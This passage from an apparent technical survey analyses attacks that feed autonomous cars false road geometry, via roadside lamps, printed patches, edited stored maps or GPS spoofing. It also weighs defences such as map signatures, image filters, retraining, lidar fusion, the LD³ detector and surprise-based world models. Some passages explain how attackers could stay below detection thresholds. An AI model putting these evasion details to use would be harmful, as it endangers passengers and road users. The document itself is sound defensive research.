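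This difference between the two drifts applies to one intersection, and it could change with the size of the errors. The measures were collisions and distance to other vehicles, so the results provide little evidence about whether vehicles leave the road.

The method's main strength is that it shows what caused a failure. If only the road edge differs between two runs and the car leaves its lane in just one of them, the change to the edge caused the departure. Camera attacks on VAD can't provide this evidence. Researchers can also increase the error in small steps until the car fails, and use the same test on cars with different sensors.

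Error injection can't show whether anyone could produce the same error in a real car. A software edit can move one road edge by exactly 1 m and hold it there, while a roadside lamp may shift it by 0.4 m in one frame, delete it in the next and also disrupt the object detector. An injected error also bypasses any check in the perception system that would have rejected it. Its frequency in the experiment doesn't indicate how often it occurs on the road. The method also needs a boundary between perception and planning, which an end-to-end model may not have.

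The probability of harm is roughly the probability that a false edge reaches the planner, multiplied by the probability that the car then does something dangerous. An injection test measures only the second probability. If a lamp produces a given false edge in 30% of attempts and the planner leaves its lane in 50% of the cases with that edge, the attack succeeds in about 15% of attempts.

### Failures that occur without an attacker

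The five properties assume that deliberate errors look different from accidental ones. In at least two cases, they may not.

Wang and colleagues report that the kinds of failure they found with MIRAGE also appear in unaltered nuScenes images and in their own road footage. They describe natural shadows and road textures that mislead map models as the actual threat, and MIRAGE's search as a tool for finding them. However, MapTR can miss a boundary because of a shadow, a worn kerb or a parked van, so a similar error doesn't prove a similar cause. To show that a natural shadow caused an error, the team would have to compare images of the same place with and without the shadow.

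The other case is the straightened fork. MapTR drew 31 of 100 asymmetric scenes as symmetric without any interference. Even if an attack always straightened the fork, a straightened fork would be only about three times as likely with an attacker as without one (1 / 0.31 ≈ 3.2). If there were an attacker at one fork in 10,000, attacks would cause only about one in 3,100 straightened forks. The map alone is thus very weak evidence of an attack, even for someone who knows the real road forks.

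If a fork appears correctly on the maps of cars that pass in the morning but is missing from the map of every car that passes in the afternoon, something has changed at the site, not just in one car's sensors. The cause could be an attack or only the position of the sun. An investigator would have to examine the camera images or visit the site to tell a lamp from a low sun, or a painted line from a tar seam.

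A false edge is equally harmful to passengers whether a sensor fault or an attacker caused it, and a planner that could tolerate one would be safer in both cases. The cause matters for estimating the risk, because a manufacturer can measure how often natural failures occur by driving enough kilometres. An attacker can repeat a rare failure at will, so its natural frequency is not an upper limit on how often it will happen.

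### Why fault tests are not enough

A car can pass demanding fault tests and still follow a false road, because the tests usually report an average over many random errors, while an attacker needs only one error that works. In Xiong and Chang's tests of a language-guided policy, this difference changed the result from 0% to 62%.

Many faults also produce warning signs that the software can respond to. If a camera stops sending images, the software can slow or stop the car. A policy may score well in fault tests largely because of such reactions. A false road with smooth edges and normal lane widths produces no such warning, so the car continues without slowing down.

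A planner that resists spoofed geometry can still be vulnerable to faults. For example, one that steers only by the route would seem to resist a false road edge, but it might drive off the road if a late data packet left it with an old route.

To find out how much of the danger comes from the attacker's choices, an experiment would have to hold everything else constant. For the 1 m drift, the same planner could drive the same routes in closed loop with five versions of the map:

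1. the correct map;
2. a map with 750 randomly flipped pixels;
3. a map with the 1 m drift, to a random side and starting at a random time;
4. a map with an error of up to 1 m copied from the output of a real map model during a sensor fault;
5. a map with the 1 m drift, to a side and starting at a time that an attacker has chosen for this planner.

Comparing versions 2 and 3 would show the effect of coherence, because both change the same number of pixels. Comparing versions 3 and 5 would show the effect of choosing. Version 4 would show whether realistic faults are closer to the noise or to the attack. The false edges should last equally long in each version, and the route and the other vehicles should stay the same, except in separate runs that vary them.

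If the attacker tries 400 combinations of side and starting time and keeps the worst, a fair comparison also includes the worst of 400 random ones. Otherwise the result mixes the benefit of a clever search with the benefit of many attempts. The main measure could be the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane, and a second could be the share of runs in which the car leaves the lane.

Such an experiment needs more runs than most existing studies have used. Reliably distinguishing a car that leaves its lane in 10% of runs from one that does so in 15% takes about 680 independent runs of each version. In CARLA, these runs mainly require computing time.

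## Detecting false geometry and limiting its effect

Engineers can try to stop a false road edge at five points: in the stored map, the camera images, the map model, the finished map and the planner. The table lists what a defence at each point can catch and what defeats it.

| Where it acts | Defence | What it can catch | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored map | Signature and version number | Files that someone altered or replaced after release | A false lane that the supplier signed |
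| Camera images | Filters that remove fine patterns | Pixel noise | Shadows, road markings and glare |
| Map model | Extra training, or lidar as a second input | Some missing or misplaced turns | Interference that hides enough of the turn |
| Finished map | Smoothing, or comparison with other evidence | Jagged lines, and edges that contradict another source | Smooth edits that every source shares |
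| Planner | Training on false maps, surprise detection, cautious driving | Sudden or implausible changes | Gradual changes, and attackers who want the car to stop |

### Signatures and version checks on stored maps

A supplier can sign each map file before releasing it. The supplier's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The car recalculates the hash and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. If an attacker has moved even one lane point by a centimetre, the hash changes and the check fails. This would stop the attack on the map server that Zheng and colleagues assume, as long as the server doesn't also hold the secret key. The car needs to repeat the check whenever it loads the map, because an attacker could overwrite the file after installation.

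A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from sending an old map. The file is genuine, but it may show a junction as it was before the city rebuilt it. A signed version number lets the car reject any map older than the one it has. If the attacker blocks updates instead, the car keeps its old map, so the file also needs an expiry date.

These checks don't protect against a false lane that the supplier accepted as genuine. If an insider edits the master map, or survey cars record false markings, the supplier signs the error with the rest of the map. A supplier could reduce this risk by listing every lane that has moved since the last release and requiring separate evidence for each. Signatures also don't prevent position errors or protect a map that the car builds on board.

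### Filters on camera images

Wang and colleagues applied three filters to attacked images before giving them to MapTR. JPEG compression discards fine detail. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 × 3 square around it. DiffPure, a form of diffusion purification, adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, which should bring the image closer to ordinary photographs. The table gives the average number of boundaries MapTR detected per scene, and the percentages show how much of the attack's effect each filter undid.

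| Attack | Clean images | Attacked images | JPEG | Median filter | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, pixel noise | 8.14 | 2.28 | 5.45 (54%) | 7.01 (81%) | 6.99 (80%) |
| Removal, roadside patch | 8.14 | 6.58 | 7.61 (66%) | 7.93 (87%) | 7.89 (84%) |
| Removal, MIRAGE | 8.14 | 3.44 | 4.35 (19%) | 5.12 (36%) | 4.97 (33%) |
| Injection, MIRAGE | 8.97 | 10.89 | 10.76 (7%) | 10.29 (31%) | 9.42 (77%) |

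The median filter restored 80.7% of the detections lost to pixel noise but only 35.7% of those lost to MIRAGE, the search for misleading shadows and road surfaces. Pixel noise changes from one pixel to the next, so a median of nine pixels removes most of it. A shadow covers thousands of pixels, so it passes through almost unchanged. DiffPure worked much better against invented boundaries than against missing ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that it smooths away the line-like features that MapTR mistakes for boundaries, but leaves in place the shadows and textures that hide real ones.

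The test counts boundaries without checking their positions, so a filtered map could have the right number of boundaries in the wrong places. The study also doesn't report what the filters do to clean images. Some of MIRAGE's resistance may come from how it regenerates each image, because no filter can restore a kerb that the diffusion model has redrawn less clearly. The pixel attack didn't account for the filters. An attacker who included a median filter in the search would probably find noise that survives it, so 80.7% is likely optimistic.

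The patch result may not apply to real roadside interference either. The test used a small printed pattern of 60 × 120 pixels, but a bright lamp's glare hides the turn, and filtering can't recover parts of the road that the camera didn't record.

Another option is to reject images that look unrealistic, but the two vision-language models that judged MIRAGE's images accepted most of them. Even the model with fewer false alarms rejected 1.5% of the original nuScenes images. At that rate, a car that checked two images per second would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds.

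Wang and colleagues also propose checking whether a shadow fits the position of the sun and the time of day, but they didn't test this. Such a check could expose a painted or projected shadow. It would miss real shadows that happen to mislead the map model, and the stripes of real sunlight that researchers have used to steer a car out of its lane.

### Retraining the map model

To weaken MapTR's bias towards symmetric roads, Lou and colleagues trained the finished model for ten more passes through the 2,471 asymmetric training frames. They then repeated their attacks on the same 100 test scenes. Each arrow in the table points from the original model's value to the retrained model's value.

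| Attack | Boundary AP | Scenes with a planning failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% → 52.7% | Not reported for the retrained model |
| Straightening, light | 39.9% → 46.7% | Unreachable goal: 44% → 33% |
| Straightening, patch | 39.0% → 41.8% | Unreachable goal: 44% → 41% |
| Early turn, light | 46.2% → 49.7% | Unsafe path: 26% → 21% |
| Early turn, patch | 44.2% → 49.5% | Unsafe path: 17% → 18% |

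Retraining clearly helped against light that straightens the road, but helped little or not at all against the patch. The patch used for straightening lowered boundary AP by 9.9 points before retraining and by 10.9 points afterwards. The retrained model drew better maps in general but was no more resistant to this attack.

Lou and colleagues' text doesn't quite match their tables. The text says boundary AP improves by 5.2% without an attack, but the tables show an improvement of 3.8 points. The text also reports a reduction in unsafe paths of up to 3%, but the tables show a reduction of 5 points with light and an increase of 1 point with a patch.

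The defence is hard to judge without planning results for undisturbed scenes. If retraining lowered the share of these scenes with an unreachable goal from 27% to 16%, the light would still add 17 percentage points, and the whole gain would come from fewer ordinary mistakes. The study also doesn't report how the retrained model performs on symmetric roads. A model trained only on forks and merges might start to draw turns on straight roads.

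An alarm for high model uncertainty can't replace this training, because MapTR's confidence is higher when it wrongly straightens a fork than when it draws one.

### Adding lidar

A lamp or a printed patch disturbs cameras but not lidar, which measures the shape of the kerb directly. Lou and colleagues tested how much adding lidar helps, using a version of the map model GeMap that combines both sensors.

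| Measure | Cameras only: no attack → light / patch | Cameras and lidar: no attack → light / patch |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an unreachable goal | 19% → 36% / 39% | 15% → 27% / 26% |
| Scenes with an unsafe path | 10% → 26% / 21% | 10% → 18% / 16% |

With lidar, the attacks added 29% to 50% fewer failures, but up to 27% of scenes still had an unreachable goal and up to 18% had an unsafe path. The early-turn attack with light lowered the combined model's boundary AP by only 0.3 points but added eight unsafe scenes.

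The attacks still work because the model blends the two sensors' features before it draws a line. Lou and colleagues conclude that the camera images remain critical for recognizing map elements. A stricter design would draw one road edge from lidar alone and another from the cameras, and compare them. This would help most where the road has a kerb or barrier, and least where asphalt meets level ground. Lou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also target both sensors, either by combining the lamp with false laser returns or by placing an object whose shape misleads the lidar and whose surface pattern misleads the cameras.

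### Smoothing the finished map

Zheng and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning a map just before a trajectory predictor uses it. For raster maps, they used a morphological filter, which deletes marks and fills gaps too small to contain a 3 × 3 square of pixels. For vector maps, they smoothed the points along each lane. The table gives the forecast errors in metres over ten scenarios without an attack, under attack, and under attack with the defence.

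| Model | Map | Average error | Error after six seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Raster | 1.31 / 2.05 / 1.32 | 2.64 / 5.02 / 2.75 |
| AgentFormer | Raster | 2.21 / 3.72 / 2.23 | 5.13 / 9.31 / 5.27 |
| PGP | Vector | 0.80 / 1.35 / 1.12 | 1.23 / 3.05 / 2.36 |
| LaPred | Vector | 1.10 / 1.71 / 1.01 | 2.04 / 3.93 / 3.28 |

The raster filter removed almost all of the damage, but this attack was easy to undo. It changed each pixel by at most 3% in a map whose true pixels are all 0 or 1, so rounding each pixel to the nearest whole number would have restored the map exactly.

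Smoothing the vector maps was less effective. After six seconds, PGP's error was still nearly twice its normal value and LaPred's was 61% above normal. But LaPred's average error fell below its value without an attack. Zheng and colleagues say that smoothing doesn't affect forecasts from clean maps, so this improvement may be due to chance in a small sample.

A simple smoother shows why neither method would stop a realistic false road. Suppose it replaces the sideways position yᵢ of each lane point with

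¼yᵢ₋₁ + ½yᵢ + ¼yᵢ₊₁.

If an attacker moves alternate points 1 m to the left and 1 m to the right, the smoother cancels the shifts completely. If the attacker instead bends the lane into a curve with a radius of 50 m, and the points are 1 m apart, the smoother moves each point by only 5 mm, so the false bend remains. The 1 m drift of both road edges in the earlier example also remains.

### Checking the car's position against the lane lines

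To catch a smooth false road, the car has to compare it with something else. The best-tested comparison is LD³, a defence against GPS spoofing from *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*. It calculates the car's distance from the lane centre in two ways. One value, Dₚ, comes from the estimated position and the stored map. The other, Dₗ, comes from the lane lines that a camera detects. With each new camera result, LD³ updates a running total:

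Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |Dₚ − Dₗ| − b)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit τ. The study set b to 0.6 m and τ to 0.1 m. If the two distances differ by 0.65 m, S grows by 0.05 m per camera result and exceeds τ at the third. A difference of 0.6 m or less does not increase S, however long it lasts.

LD³ detected all 562 simulated attacks in four recorded drives, including one with snow on the road, and raised no false alarms. On average, it detected them before the position error reached 0.5 m, and always before the car would have touched a lane line. An older method, which predicts the car's movement from its steering and speed, did little better than guessing. On a drive with many bends, its predictions were wrong by more than a metre on average after one second.

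The perfect result may overstate the detector's accuracy, because the team chose b and τ using the same four drives and many of the attacks began only moments apart in the same recording. A separate night drive of about 25 km also produced no false alarms and no missed attacks in 98 attacked and 98 normal segments. But over such a short distance, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as one every 8 km.

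In a further test at up to 4 m/s, a car-sized vehicle using LD³ stopped within 0.1 m of the lane centre, whereas without LD³ it strayed more than 2 m. The lane position came from the map and the vehicle's true position instead of a camera, so the test shows that the response works in a real vehicle, but not that the lane detection does.

In the study's calculation, an attacker who knows the settings could stay below the limit and still shift the car by 0.7 m. An unusually large error in the lane detector could increase the shift to between 1.06 and 1.29 m, depending on the drive. This is less than the study's 1.3 m threshold for a successful attack on local roads, but more than the roughly 0.9 m that Shen and colleagues calculated for leaving the pavement. Even a constant error of 0.6 m, which never triggers the alarm, would put a 1.9 m wide car over the line in a 3.0 m wide lane. The team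 can't simply lower b, because the two distances differed by almost 0.6 m at times in normal driving.

LD³ should also detect a lane that someone has shifted in the stored map, since the camera's lane lines would no longer match it. But it switches off where the map shows no lane markings, such as at many junctions. Someone who edits the map can choose to attack at such a place, which a GPS spoofer can't do. The study doesn't consider attackers who target the position estimate and the lane detector at the same time.

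### A boundary that moves while landmarks stay put

A similar rule could check road edges in the map built on board. Let δ be the sideways distance between the observed boundary and its position in the stored map. The car measures the same distance for landmarks such as poles, signs and building corners, and takes their median, m. The median shows how far a position error has moved everything together. The rule flags the boundary if

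|δ − m| > 0.5 m

in at least eight of the last ten maps. The table applies it to some invented cases.

| Situation | Landmarks, m | Boundary, δ | Difference | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small position error | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | No |
| GPS spoofing | 1.0 m | 1.1 m | 0.1 m | No |
| False edge caused by a lamp | 0.1 m | 1.1 m | 1.0 m | Yes |
| False edge in the stored map | 0.1 m | 1.1 m | 1.0 m | Yes |
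| Edge moved for roadworks | 0.1 m | 1.1 m | 1.0 m | Yes |

GPS spoofing moves the landmarks and the boundary together, so the car needs a second rule that flags a large m. The last three cases produce the same numbers. At the roadworks, the live map is right and the stored map is out of date, but the rule measures only the disagreement between them. If roadworks have moved the edge at one site in 1,000 and an attacker has moved it at one in 1,000,000, only about one flag in 1,000 points to an attack.

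The car can't solve this by always trusting the same source. If it falls back on the stored map whenever the rule raises a flag, it may drive into a barrier at the next roadworks. If it always trusts the live map, it will follow the lamp's false edge. It needs more evidence about the particular site:

- **Lidar.** A temporary barrier reflects laser pulses, while a false edge caused by glare has no object behind it. A temporary painted line has no height, so this test is weaker for paint.
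- **Earlier maps.** If a side road was visible a second ago and has now disappeared, one of the maps is wrong. But if the lamp is in view during the whole approach, every map may show the same false edge.
- **Notices of planned work.** A road authority could send these to cars, although emergency repairs would often be missing.
- **Other vehicles.** Cars that drive through a supposed boundary show that it is false.

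The value of the last test depends on traffic. If 60 cars an hour use a side road and the approaching car can observe it for 3 s, it has only about a 5% chance of seeing one. Records of where earlier cars drove would help much more. If individual cars typically drive 0.3 m from the middle of their lane, the average position of nine cars is typically off by only 0.1 m, so a false shift of 1 m would stand out. Such records would need the same protection against false reports as crowd-sourced maps.

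### Training planners on false maps

A driving policy could also learn to cope with false geometry. During training in a simulator, developers could shift the road edges in the policy's map while still basing the reward on the simulator's actual road. No driving policy in the studies discussed here was trained this way.

Training on false edges could help the policy only if another input revealed the error. If the edges are false in 5% of training runs but the route and traffic are correct, the policy can learn to follow the route and traffic when they contradict the edges. But if the route moves with the edges and the road is empty, a false map looks exactly like a true map of a different road. The policy then does best to follow the edges, since they are right 95% of the time. Training could also teach the policy to ignore the edges altogether, and it would then fail where the road has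 changed and only the edges show the change.

### Surprise in world models

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, tested a defence that doesn't need examples of each disturbance. It uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how a situation will develop. At each step, the model predicts its next internal state from past observations alone, then estimates the same state with the new sensor data included. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two estimates, which measures how much the new data changed the prediction.

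If some inputs cause unusually high surprise, the software looks for a subset that causes less, and the policy acts on that subset. Training with inputs randomly removed taught the model to work without some of them.

The team tested the method in CARLA on tasks such as turning right and responding to a stop sign. They corrupted up to five of the agent's inputs, which included a BEV image, with noise, glare, blocked areas or delays, but always left at least one input intact. With the method, the agent usually kept more of its reward than agents without it. Under one kind of random noise, it did about as well as an agent that had trained on that noise.

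The team didn't test false road shapes, which differ from these disturbances in a way that matters for surprise. In a simple model with one dimension, suppose the predicted and updated positions of a road edge both have a standard deviation of σ and differ by Δ. The surprise is then

Δ² / (2σ²).

With σ = 0.2 m, an edge that jumps by 1 m causes a surprise of 12.5. If the attacker moves the edge in 20 steps of 5 cm, and the model updates to each new position before the next step, each step causes a surprise of only 0.03. All 20 steps add up to 0.6, one-twentieth of the surprise from the single jump.

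The method could reject correct input. Once the model's predictions have adjusted to a gradually shifted lane, a camera that suddenly shows the real lane causes surprise. Real roadworks would also cause surprise, because they don't match the model's predictions.

For agents with only one sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues propose a different test. The model reconstructs the current image without using its memory of earlier ones. If the error is too large, the agent rejects the image and acts on the model's prediction instead. An image with heavy noise should fail this test, but one showing a false road that resembles the training roads would probably pass.

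### Responding when sources disagree

Detection helps only if the car then responds safely. LD³ brakes at 4 m/s² and tries to stop the car in its lane, so it has to keep steering while the car slows down. At the average highway speed in the tests, 27.3 m/s, stopping takes nearly 7 s and 93 m. When the car braked but kept steering by the false position, more than 75% of the attacks on one highway drive still succeeded, even though LD³ had detected all of them.

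The full version combines both estimates of the car's distance from the lane centre, and gives less weight to the one that has recently put the car further from the centre. If these distances add up to 4 m for one source and 1 m for the other, their geometric mean is √(4 × 1) = 2 m, and the sources receive uncertainty scores of 4/2 = 2 and 1/2 = 0.5. If the scores alone set the weights, the second source would count four times as much as the first. The design doesn't assume that either source is free from spoofing, and following the source with the smaller distance requires less steering. With this method, no attack achieved its goal. In four highway cases the car briefly crossed a lane line, but it always stopped inside its lane.

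An attacker may, however, want the car to stop. The LD³ team fed their defence the lane errors caused by the printed road patch from Dirty Road Patch. The car stayed in its lane while braking, which the team counted as a success. But the patch wouldn't have affected this car without LD³, because the car normally steers by its estimated position. With LD³, someone who can mislead only the lane detector can make the car stop on the road.

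The LD³ study argues that a stop in the lane shouldn't cause a collision if the driver behind keeps a safe distance, but Wang and colleagues call unwarranted emergency stops "immediate collision hazards". At 27.3 m/s, a driver who takes 2 s to react travels 55 m before braking, and many drivers follow more closely than that. Even without a collision, an attacker could block a junction by stopping one car after another.

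False alarms also make cars stop needlessly. If a check runs 20 times a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, a car stops needlessly about once every 14 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would make about 720 such stops a day. Raising the alarm threshold reduces this number but lets larger false shifts go undetected.

A less drastic response is to drive only where both maps show road. Suppose the stored map shows a lane 3.5 m wide and the live map shows it 1 m further to the right. The overlap is 2.5 m wide, which leaves 0.3 m on each side of a 1.9 m wide car. As long as one map is right, the overlap lies inside the real lane, and the car doesn't have to determine which one. If the maps differ by more than 1.6 m, the car no longer fits and has to stop. An attacker would have to falsify both maps in the same way to lead the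 car off the road, but could block it by falsifying only one.

If one map shows a side road and the other doesn't, the car can continue straight and choose another route. It may have missed its turn by the time it passes a roadside lamp or patch, but it will still be on the road. It can also slow down before deciding. At 5 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 3 m, so it can approach a disputed edge and measure it from close up.
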